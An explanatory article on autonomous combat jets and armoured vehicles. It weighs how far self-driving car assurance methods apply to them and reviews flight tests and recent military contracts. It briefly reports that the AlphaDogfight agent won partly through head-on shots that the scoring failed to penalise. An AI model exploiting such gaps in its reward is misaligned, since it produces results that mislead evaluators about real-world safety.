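# Autonomous combat aircraft and armoured vehicles: what carries over from self-driving cars

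## From self-driving cars to combat aircraft and armoured vehicles

Autonomous combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are military machines that software flies or drives in place of a pilot or crew. Some have no room for a person. Others are ordinary vehicles fitted with sensors and computers, which a soldier can still drive. They differ from the remotely piloted drones that air forces have used since the 1990s. An operator steers those drones more or less continuously over a radio link, whereas an autonomous machine takes an order, such as a destination or an area to patrol, and computes its movements on board. Examples include the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which are uncrewed jets meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, and the self-driving squad vehicles that the US Army has tried out.

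Much of the technology has a civilian counterpart. A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, does a related job on city streets, and companies that wrote software for cars and trucks now sell it to armed forces. The software's civilian safety record is far from certain to carry over, because the car industry's methods for showing that a vehicle is safe rely on assumptions about roads, traffic and other people's good faith, most of which don't hold on a battlefield.

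### The autonomy chain

The software in a robotaxi, an uncrewed jet and a self-driving tracked vehicle runs the same loop many times a second. It turns sensor readings into a picture of nearby objects and surfaces (sensing), computes where the vehicle is and how it is moving (localisation), estimates what everything nearby will do over the next few seconds (prediction), picks a path (planning), and sends commands to keep the vehicle on it (control).

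An error early in the chain carries through to the later stages, even when those stages work as intended. If the sensing software labels a cyclist as a signpost, the prediction software assigns the cyclist a speed of zero, the planner draws a path through the spot where the cyclist is about to be, and the controller follows that path precisely. Delays also cause problems. Kodiak AI (2026), a Californian maker of self-driving systems for trucks, uses general-purpose processors to gather data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and to support path planning. The company notes that sensor processing, localisation and path planning are all sensitive to delay and hard to split among processors working in parallel.

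Byron Boots, who runs the Seattle company Overland AI, described a slightly different chain for its off-road military vehicles. According to HotNews.ro's *Schimbare de abordare a pușcașilor marini americani*, he told reporters that the vehicle perceives its surroundings, represents them, plans a route and controls itself, and that an operator can take over remotely. His list has no separate step for predicting what others will do. Leaving it out may be a fair simplification in empty country, but prediction is the step a car can least do without on a city street, and it is arguably the hardest step in air combat.

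| Link | Robotaxi | Combat jet | Tracked vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Lidar, cameras and radar, for vehicles, people, signals and lane markings | Airspeed and attitude sensors, radar, infrared, and tracks that other aircraft send by radio | Cameras, lidar and thermal imagers, for ditches, vegetation and ground that will bear the weight |
| Localisation | Satellite navigation, motion sensors and a stored map of each street | Satellite navigation and motion sensors; height, attitude and airspeed matter as much as position | Motion sensors, cameras, and satellite navigation where it works; track rotation misleads when the tracks slip |
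| Prediction | Drivers and pedestrians who mostly follow the traffic rules | Aircraft and missiles, some of them trying to defeat the jet | How soil and slope will affect the vehicle; soldiers, civilians and enemies nearby |
| Planning | A path along a lane, within a legal route | A manoeuvre in three dimensions, within limits of fuel, airspeed and structural load | A route over open ground that trades speed against getting stuck, rolling over or being visible |
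| Control | Steering, brakes and throttle | Control surfaces and engine, without any option of stopping | The speeds of the two tracks, with a response that changes in mud or sand |

Aircraft engineers also divide the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft stable and on course, and handles takeoff and landing. It descends from the autopilot, and engineers have decades of experience in checking it. Mission autonomy turns an order such as "patrol here" into tactics and manoeuvres. It is newer, and parts of it may be produced by machine learning, in which case no engineer wrote the rule behind a given turn. A robotaxi has almost no counterpart to mission autonomy, because the passenger supplies an address and the car needs no tactics to get there. Driving software from the car industry can therefore replace a good deal of what a military driver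 does with the wheel and pedals, but much less of what a vehicle commander does.

### What assurance means

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably where people intend to use it. The place matters most here, because a million uneventful self-driving miles in Phoenix are evidence only about Phoenix until someone argues that they apply elsewhere.

Verification and validation produce most of the evidence. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. If the specification calls for a vehicle to stop within 40 metres on dry gravel, engineers measure whether it does. Validation checks whether those requirements suit the job. For example, 40 metres may be too long when dust hides a soldier walking in front. A vehicle can pass every verification test and still fail validation. This risk is especially high for military systems because nobody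 can specify in advance everything an opponent will try.

Car companies keep the problem manageable by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) in which they design an automated system to work. A robotaxi's ODD might cover certain districts of one city, up to a certain speed, with no snow. Testers then know which conditions to cover, and the operator can keep the cars in the garage when conditions fall outside the ODD.

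A contested environment, in which an opponent actively tries to jam, deceive, damage or destroy the system, takes away much of that comfort. A commander under attack cannot always wait for the fog to lift, and an enemy who learns the limits of a vehicle's ODD has good reason to force the vehicle outside them. The term is also common in marketing, including that of most of the companies below, so it is worth asking each time which attacks the tests included.

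### The SAE levels grade the driving

The best-known scale of vehicle autonomy comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose standard J3016 first appeared in 2014. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, if the system cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable state, which for a car is usually a stop. Level 4 applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed to handle. Level 5 would mean driving anywhere that a competent person could. Robotaxis with empty driver's seats operate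 at Level 4.

The SAE's driving automation standard was not meant for weapons and fits them badly. It covers motor vehicles on roads, which excludes jets and also tanks when they drive off-road. Its definition of driving is a more important limit. The "dynamic driving task" includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It does not include choosing a destination, and choosing a target is even further outside its scope.

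SAE levels classify a vehicle by who drives it, and US weapons policy uses a separate vocabulary for who selects the target. A description of an armed vehicle needs both. For example, one truck might drive itself at Level 4 and carry missiles that cannot leave the launcher until an officer has picked and approved a target. Another might have a corporal at the wheel and a turret that fires by itself at anything with the right radar signature. Most people would worry about the second truck, but it is at Level 0, the bottom of the SAE scale, because a human drives it.

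Companies do not always distinguish between autonomous driving and autonomous weapon use. In March 2026, Epirus unveiled the Leonidas Autonomous Ground Vehicle, a self-driving truck with a high-power microwave weapon that disables drones. The company says the vehicle provides a counter-drone capability "that can be operated without human intervention or teleoperated" (Epirus, 2026). That could describe the driving, the weapon or both. It probably refers to the driving, since most of the announcement is about mobility, but the company should have made this clear to buyers.

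*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the US military's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is still tied to the effector, the part that strikes, and should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force. It cites Ukraine and Russia, where such software is already in the field. If that is right, the decision that matters may take place in a command program that assigns targets to dozens of vehicles, rather than in the truck or the missile, and each vehicle could still have an unremarkable rating.

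### From the Mojave to the car industry and back

Self-driving cars first borrowed from military research. In 2000 the US Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to speed up work on ground vehicles with prize races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless run of about 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. Nobody finished, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles, including a large Oshkosh military truck, completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's modified Volkswagen won in just under seven hours. DARPA held the 2007 Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air base, with traffic rules and other moving cars. Six teams finished, and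 Carnegie Mellon won.

The car industry gained more from this than the Army did. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project it started in 2009 and later renamed Waymo. Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker whose founder had entered the early races, developed a spinning lidar that became standard equipment on self-driving prototypes. Neither of Congress's two goals was met by its deadline. It was June 2026 before the Marine Corps placed what Boots calls the first US military production agreement with a ground-autonomy company as prime contractor. Military Times' *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026) puts the order at "about a dozen" vehicles, for delivery in about nine months. The vehicles will first carry supplies for an air-defence unit.

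Kodiak is the clearest case of self-driving software returning to military use. In 2022 the company, then called Kodiak Robotics, won an Army contract worth up to $49.9 million, though the Army may have paid much less. The contract came through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Harshberger reported in *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award* that Kodiak was to spend one year adapting its truck software to Army uses and a second putting it on off-road vehicles in difficult terrain. The technical case for the transfer was mostly about maps. Many self-driving systems depend on a detailed stored map and struggle where signals are poor or the map fails. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, said that his trucks perceive their surroundings in real time and need no such map. This is a sensible reason to expect Kodiak's software to transfer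 better than most, though the claim comes from the company selling the software.

Kodiak AI took on more military work in 2026. In February, Daigle (2026) reported in *AI-enabled autonomous vehicles nets Kodiak AI a Marine Corps contract* that Kodiak would fit its self-driving system to ROGUE-Fires, an uncrewed Marine Corps missile-launcher vehicle that operators have so far steered remotely. The Leonidas truck came in March. On 7 May, Kodiak AI (2026) announced a wider partnership with General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank, under which the two will bid together for Army vehicle programmes.

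General Dynamics Land Systems describes the first joint vehicle, the Leonidas, as an adapted commercial Ford F-600. Although the partnership includes a tank maker, it has so far put self-driving truck software into a truck rather than an armoured vehicle. Both companies say a commercial chassis ensures reliability and lowers cost, but the announcement includes no test results to support this. The claim that the Kodiak Driver "is operating driverlessly today" is better supported, though the evidence is limited. In August 2026 Kodiak's trucks were running with empty cabs in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, and driverless runs on public highways were still planned for later in the year. Epirus had already advertised the same system for everything from highways to unstructured off-road terrain. It may well be able to drive in all of those places, but the evidence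 from driving with nobody aboard comes mainly from the Permian Basin.

Applied Intuition came to defence from automotive simulation. It started in 2017 with software that car makers use to test driving systems on thousands of virtual streets before trying them on real ones. According to Harshberger's report, it also received the Army award that went to Kodiak. In *Intelligent Defense*, the company now offers autonomy software, simulation and mission systems "from sea to space", and claims to have turned a bare Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light Army troop carrier, into a fully autonomous one in ten days. If true, that is impressive integration work. But the ten days cover fitting the equipment and getting the vehicle driving, and are little evidence of whether soldiers can safely walk beside it at night.

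Some military projects reuse a civilian vehicle but not civilian self-driving software. In October 2026 GM Defense, General Motors' military arm, showed an uncrewed vehicle based on the Chevrolet Silverado pickup, with autonomy software from Scout AI, a defence start-up. Defense Daily's *GM Defense Unveils New UGV, Aims To Have Tech Demonstrator Ready* (2026) gives June 2027 as the target for a working demonstrator. A GM Defense executive conceded that no Army programme line directly supported the vehicle and that the company was taking a risk. GM can apply its extensive knowledge of the reliability of the Silverado's axles to the new vehicle, but that knowledge does not help predict how Scout AI's software will behave.

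Self-driving technology carries over less directly to combat aircraft than to armoured vehicles. A truck's driving software cannot fly a jet, and most of the companies that write mission autonomy for jets come from the defence and aerospace industries. Aircraft developers can instead adopt the car industry's methods: large-scale simulation, libraries of test scenarios, and structured safety arguments.

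### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to buy autonomous systems in bulk. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. As of December 2026 the command is still a proposal. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation in law, but an analysis in the National Law Review holds that the president can establish it himself and then notify Congress, although the budget and purchasing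 powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Support in the annual defence bill looks weak, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Funding is also uncertain. Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, separate from another $53.6 billion in the regular 2027 budget request (Military Times, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). The $50 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Congress has not approved (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026), and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee says a bill of that size will not pass (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*).

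Most of what has reached the troops is small and expendable. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems among the year's deliveries to US forces in the Middle East. But the Army's own orders, issued on 1 October, include faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's summary. The Army therefore has two years at most to develop the vehicles and show that they are safe. Two weeks after the orders, Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away". He named none, though testing requirements are an obvious candidate when a programme is short of time.

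How useful the car industry's work is under these conditions depends on three questions. The first is whether mileage, simulations and safety arguments from public roads provide any assurance for a fighter or a tank. The second is what changes when an enemy is trying to make the machine fail, which self-driving cars did not face in Phoenix traffic. The third is where a human keeps control over the machine's movement and, separately, over its weapons.

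## How an autonomous combat aircraft flies and what flight tests have shown

Flying is in some ways easier for software than driving. A jet at 30,000 feet has no kerbs, cyclists or parked vans around it, and the nearest other aircraft is usually miles away. Its motion is also easier to predict. Given the jet's speed, weight, thrust and control surface angles, standard equations describe its motion well enough for a simulator to reproduce most of it. No equations work as well for a tank track in wet clay. Regulation also makes the task easier. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, point out that the Federal Aviation Administration tightly restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, may fly. These restrictions keep most other traffic away from the test jets, a protection that robotaxis don't have.

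The main difficulty is that an aircraft cannot stop in flight. When a robotaxi's software fails, the car can usually brake and wait for help. Until it lands, a jet must stay above its stalling speed, clear of the ground and within the loads its airframe can bear, with enough fuel left to reach a runway. There is also less time to correct mistakes. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet in a second, while the gap between two fighters approaching each other at a combined 1,200 mph shrinks by 1,760 feet. In combat, an opponent also tries to be hard to predict. Flight autonomy handles most of the easy parts of flying and mission autonomy most of the hard parts.

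### The layers of an autonomous jet

The lowest layer of software is the flight control laws, equations that convert a command, such as a roll to the right at a certain rate, into movements of the control surfaces. The F-16's designers made it slightly unstable so that it would turn quickly, and no pilot could hold it steady without the control laws. They also limit commands that would stall the aircraft or overstress its wings. Flight autonomy is the next layer up, and mission autonomy is the top layer. Each layer passes its commands to the one below.

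On a patrol, for example, mission autonomy might decide to intercept an approaching aircraft and send flight autonomy a new heading, height and speed. Flight autonomy then calculates the turn, and the control laws move the control surfaces. In a modern car, lane-keeping is roughly equivalent to flight autonomy, and electronic stability control to the control laws.

In the US programme, different companies can write the upper and lower layers. Under the plan in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy and a separate vendor supplies the mission autonomy. The two connect through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Any company that follows the standard can in principle offer mission software for any compliant aircraft, so the Air Force can get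 better tactics without going back to the manufacturer. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page for developers, officials promise that software can move between aircraft in hours rather than months.

### What a software swap does to earlier test evidence

The U.S. Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026. In its announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the service claimed that it could now update mission software "without impacting airworthiness", meaning fitness to fly safely.

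Much of the flight-test evidence plausibly still applies when the mission software changes. Hours of flight in which a jet held its altitude, coped with gusts and landed are evidence about the control laws and the flight autonomy, which new mission software doesn't change. But this holds only if these lower layers check every request and reject the dangerous ones. If they carry out every request, new mission software could fly the jet into a hillside despite the aircraft's earlier record.

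Evidence about tactics does not carry over at all when one company's mission software is replaced with another's. Two of the companies that write mission software for CCAs are Shield AI, a San Diego start-up, and Collins Aerospace, part of the defence group RTX. If Shield AI's software broke off an attack on command in a hundred flights, that would not help predict how Collins's software would respond to the same order.

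The difficult cases involve both the mission software and the flight autonomy. Suppose the old mission software never commanded more than one hard turn in ten seconds, and the new software commands six in a row, each within the limits. The flight autonomy executes them all, the jet loses speed in every turn, and it ends up at a combination of low altitude and low speed that no engineer examined. Message timing and computer load can cause similar problems. A sensible tester would keep the old results for the airframe, discard those for tactics, and run new tests on the combination. Whether a software swap really takes hours depends on how many of those new tests the Air Force requires.

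Switching between autonomy programs in flight does seem to work. According to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*, one of Anduril's CCA prototypes completed tests under Shield AI's Hivemind software, switched to Anduril's own Lattice, completed more tests, and landed. The U.S. Air Force also lists a flight in which a Northrop Grumman jet patrolled and engaged targets under Hivemind before switching back to Northrop's own Prism. Both flights are good evidence that the programs can share an aircraft, but they don't show whether the programs would behave alike in a fight.

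Unchanged software can behave differently on a new computer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin trained to dogfight in simulation. When the team ran it on a different type of graphics processor, the same networks given the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected, but had not confirmed, that the chips round numbers differently. They worked around the problem by training with inputs cut to six decimal places and outputs cut to two. A shared interface does not prevent these differences, so an airframe with a different computer may need fresh tests even when the mission software stays the same.

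### How an air combat agent learns

Lockheed Martin built its agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA ran in 2020 to prepare for the larger Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 against a single opponent at close range. DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

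The Lockheed Martin team trained its software with reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts itself to increase its total reward, without being given the right manoeuvre. The result is a policy, a function that chooses an action based on the current situation.

Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received its own position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, fuel, thrust and control-surface angles, along with the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health" in the game. None of this data contained sensor noise. The agent output the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands that a pilot gives with stick, pedals and throttle lever. It handled both mission autonomy and flight autonomy, with only the F-16's control laws below it.

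The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the formula was:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. A jet lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither jet had lost after 300 seconds, the match was a draw.

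An untrained agent almost never points its nose that precisely, so if it earned reward only for damage, it might fly for a very long time without learning anything. The team added rewards for good positions, with advice from fighter pilots. One reward depends on how many degrees the agent's nose points away from the opponent and how many degrees the agent is off the line behind the opponent's tail. It is about +1 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, about 0 when the agent is behind but pointing directly away, and about −1 when the agent is in front of the opponent's nose, whichever way the agent points. A penalty for flying low is close to zero at 1,400 feet, reaches −2 at 1,300 and is almost at its full −4 by 1,200, which gives the agent a reason to pull up well before the 1,000-foot floor.

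The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises a little more than reward:

total = sum over all steps of (reward + α × entropy)

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions, and α sets the weight given to entropy. The agent settles on one action if it clearly earns the most, because the reward then outweighs the entropy bonus. But if several actions look about as good, the bonus keeps the agent trying all of them, which helps it find manoeuvres that nobody would have suggested.

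The team trained three policies with different rewards. The "control zone" policy manoeuvred to get behind the opponent and stay there. The "aggressive shooter" took close, damaging shots from any direction, and the "conservative shooter" gave equal weight to shots at all ranges and took more care to avoid return fire. Another network, the selector, chose among the three policies ten times a second.

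The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, may be part of the reason this arrangement worked well. It was 0.99 per step for every network. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, a reward five seconds away counts about 8% as much as an immediate one. For the selector, which acts ten times a second, it counts about 60% as much. The selector can therefore learn to give up something now for a better position later, which the three policies beneath it can hardly do.

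Training one of the three policies took up to a month on a machine that ran 21 copies of the simulator in parallel. The agent first fought opponents with simple scripted behaviour, then earlier versions of itself and agents that imitated rival teams' entries. It fought more matches against the opponents it kept losing to.

In the final, the agent came second to one from a small company, Heron Systems, and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Five matches is a small sample, but the same version also played 100 matches against each of three simpler agents by the same team, winning between 62 and 65 and losing between 15 and 26. Some of its success against the human came from head-on shots. Pope and colleagues describe no penalty in the match score for a near-collision, whereas a pilot in a real F-16 would have had good reason to turn away. The agent also knew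 exactly where the human was at every moment. The team planned to add noisy and incomplete information later.

### The X-62A dogfights

In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force put machine-learning agents in control of a real fighter. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 with computers that can make it handle like other aircraft. Que Harris, a Lockheed Martin engineer, explained in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the agents send commands to the jet just as they would to a simulated model of it, which suits software trained in a simulator. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch an agent off, and separate "safety trips" in the software blocked dangerous actions.

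Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives official figures of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, at the end of the series, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two jets began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots did not have to use their switch in any of the dogfights. A speaker in a DARPA video quoted by TWZ said the agents also kept to the training rules throughout.

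The flights used real aircraft at real speeds with people aboard, and they show that a learned agent can fly a fighter very close to another one without hurting anybody. They are weaker evidence about any particular agent, because engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, changing an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The campaign was closer to 21 short tests of related systems than to one long test of a single system. The safety pilots and safety trips also let the team take risks it otherwise could not have taken. Col. James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School, said in the same video that no civil or military route yet existed for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems.

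The Pentagon has never published who won. It did not answer the question when the results came out in April 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. Kohler does not say how many engagements there were, what rules the F-16 pilot flew under, or how the agent knew where the F-16 was. The last omission matters because the AlphaDogfight agents had perfect data on their opponents. If the F-16 was transmitting its position to the X-62A, the agent had information that an enemy aircraft would not provide.

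Some officials and companies have nevertheless said that AI wins. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not identify the test. He attributed the result to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. The gap was far smaller for Lockheed Martin's simulated agent, which issued a command every 20 milliseconds and chose its tactic every 100, making it perhaps ten times as fast as a good pilot. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements, but that figure means very little without the opponents and the conditions.

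The X-62A has since flown other combat agents, including one in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin had trained to evade missiles. Stickney, in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, reports more than 100 test points with safety pilots aboard. The jet made real, violent turns, but the missiles and the launch warnings that triggered each turn were simulated. The tests therefore did not cover detecting a missile, which an aircraft in combat must do first. Students at the Test Pilot School wrote software to measure how closely the agent's behaviour in the air matched its behaviour in simulation. A close match would justify giving the simulated results more weight, so the measurements would be worth publishing. Stickney describes the match as consistent but gives no figures, and does not report how many of the simulated missiles would have hit.

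### Collaborative combat aircraft

CCAs have no cockpit and no safety pilot. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that Anduril took extra time over its software so that the jet would fly semi-autonomously from the first flight, with nobody on the ground working a stick and throttle. Taylor (2025), in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*, explains what this meant in practice. The jet followed a mission plan and handled its own controls while an operator stayed "on the loop", which usually means watching and ready to step in. This was a good test of flight autonomy, and hardly a test of tactics. (US weapons policy uses "semi-autonomous" in another sense, for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected.)

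Mission software from other companies followed in February 2026. The U.S. Air Force announced on 12 February, in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, that flight testing had started with Collins's software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. The announcement seems to have been slightly early for Shield AI, because two days later The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) quoted an Anduril executive who looked forward to flying with Shield AI's software "very soon". The software's first flight on the jet, over the Mojave Desert, became public on 26 February. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, lists mid-flight changes to the mission and some "initial operational behaviors" among the test points.

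Collins's Sidekick software carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on the YFQ-42A. General Atomics reported that the software and the aircraft exchanged data reliably. That supports A-GRA, but it doesn't show how well Sidekick would choose tactics by itself, because a person was sending the commands.

On 17 June 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for both aircraft and a marketplace of six vendors for the mission software. By then it had not reported a flight in which several CCAs worked together. Buying the aircraft before such a flight is defensible because A-GRA lets the Air Force choose or replace the software later, but only if the airframe and software are as separate as the Air Force believes. If better tactics turn out to need a different computer, different sensors or a jet that can turn harder, the Air Force will find out after it has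 paid for the aircraft.

In July the Air Force flew YFQ-44As from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in an exercise largely about ground crews. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen refuelled the jets, loaded inert missiles and launched them again, while officials from the Air Force's operational test centre collected data. A Dutch delegation attended because the Netherlands and the United States are working together on semi-autonomous aircraft. The exercise produced evidence that simulators can't provide about how many people and how much equipment a CCA needs at a remote base.

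CCAs first flew in formation on 26 October, and also practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported the flight on 10 November, after Shield AI announced it. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the company counted this as its second milestone in three weeks. The other was a flight in which an F-22 pilot gave orders to a YFQ-44A, which ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* also covered. But UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part or of which type. The number matters because two jets keeping station would be a much smaller achievement than six dividing up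 targets among themselves. Shield AI had already flown two small jet target drones in coordinated manoeuvres in 2024, so the October flight was new mainly because of the aircraft used.

The company also hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. This would be an excellent way to improve tactics, but it would be hard to accumulate evidence about them because the jet would take off each morning with software that had never been flown.

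The US Navy has used cheaper aircraft for the same kind of work. *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, published by Southern Maryland News Net, describes a demonstration on 11 December 2025 in which two jet target drones defended patrol areas off California. The drones flew under Hivemind, through the Navy's version of the A-GRA interfaces, and most of the other participants were simulated. This is a reasonable way to start because a mistake would at worst destroy a target drone, although a simulated enemy behaves only in ways its programmers thought of.

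Australia has the best-documented aircraft of this type outside the American services. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat initially for the Royal Australian Air Force, and in the summer of 2026 it flew in Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* lists the crewed aircraft in the exercise, including F-35s and an F-15EX, and quotes a Boeing executive who calls the drone "combat capable". The article does not describe what the MQ-28 did during the exercise or how much of that the software controlled.

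| Test | Real | Simulated | People's part | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, December 2025 | Two BQM-177A target drones | The F/A-18 that led them and two enemy aircraft | Nobody aboard; a remote-control operator beyond visual range | Southern Maryland News Net |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | One jet | Nothing mentioned | Nobody aboard; commands from a ground station | The Aviationist |
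| MQ-28 at Valiant Shield, June–July 2026 | The MQ-28 and crewed aircraft from several services | Not stated | Nobody aboard; form of control not stated | AVweb |
| YFQ-44A at Creech, July 2026 | Several sorties, with crewed aircraft in the same airspace | The combat scenarios | Nobody aboard; airmen serviced and loaded the jets | Military Embedded Systems |
| CCA formation, October 2026 | More than one CCA | Not stated whether the targets were real | Nobody aboard; form of control not stated | UA.News |

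The largest test so far, Emerald Flag, is just beginning. At the start of December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for the exercise, their first with a large mixed force. Trevithick and Altman put the distance at roughly 1,785 miles. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the trip is the best public evidence of their range. It does not show that they can share airspace with airliners, because the Air Force needed clearances to cross the country and crewed aircraft almost certainly escorted the drones.

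Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit that is preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live trial of the whole chain from order to action, as part of an attack by older and newer crewed fighters. He expected it to be small. He wanted to check the pilots' trust in the drones, as well as basic things such as whether the radio works and whether the button he pushes to say "target" does what it should.

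## How an autonomous armoured vehicle drives off road and what trials have shown

Unlike a jet, an uncrewed ground vehicle can usually stop when its software has a problem. Working out where it can go is harder. Roads are built to carry trucks, marked with lanes and mapped, so a robotaxi's planner can follow the middle of its lane by default. In open country the vehicle could head in any direction, and the software has to estimate from sensor data whether the ground will bear the vehicle's weight.

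DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research proposals, describes road driving as a fairly simple two-dimensional task with few classes of obstacle, detailed maps and accurate positioning. Off-road vehicles face soft soils, vegetation and hundreds of classes of obstacle, with no driving rules. Earlier military systems averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second (5.6 mph) in such terrain, according to the call. Software from the car industry does not remove the difficulty, because much commercial software assumes infrastructure such as roads, as the autonomy scientist Ethan Stump says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026).

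### Telling grass from rock

Traversability is how easily and safely a particular vehicle can cross a particular patch of ground. Software usually stores traversability estimates in a cost map, a grid around the vehicle in which each cell holds a number. Firm, level dirt gets a low number and a boulder a very high one. The planner then looks for a route whose cells add up to a low total.

The simplest way to fill in the grid uses geometry alone. The software sorts the lidar's points into cells, fits a plane to the points in each cell, and computes slope, roughness and height. This is fast and works well for walls, tree trunks and steep banks. But a clump of grass and a rock that are both 80 centimetres tall produce points at the same height. As *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) points out, a geometric method may rate the two as similarly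 difficult to cross.

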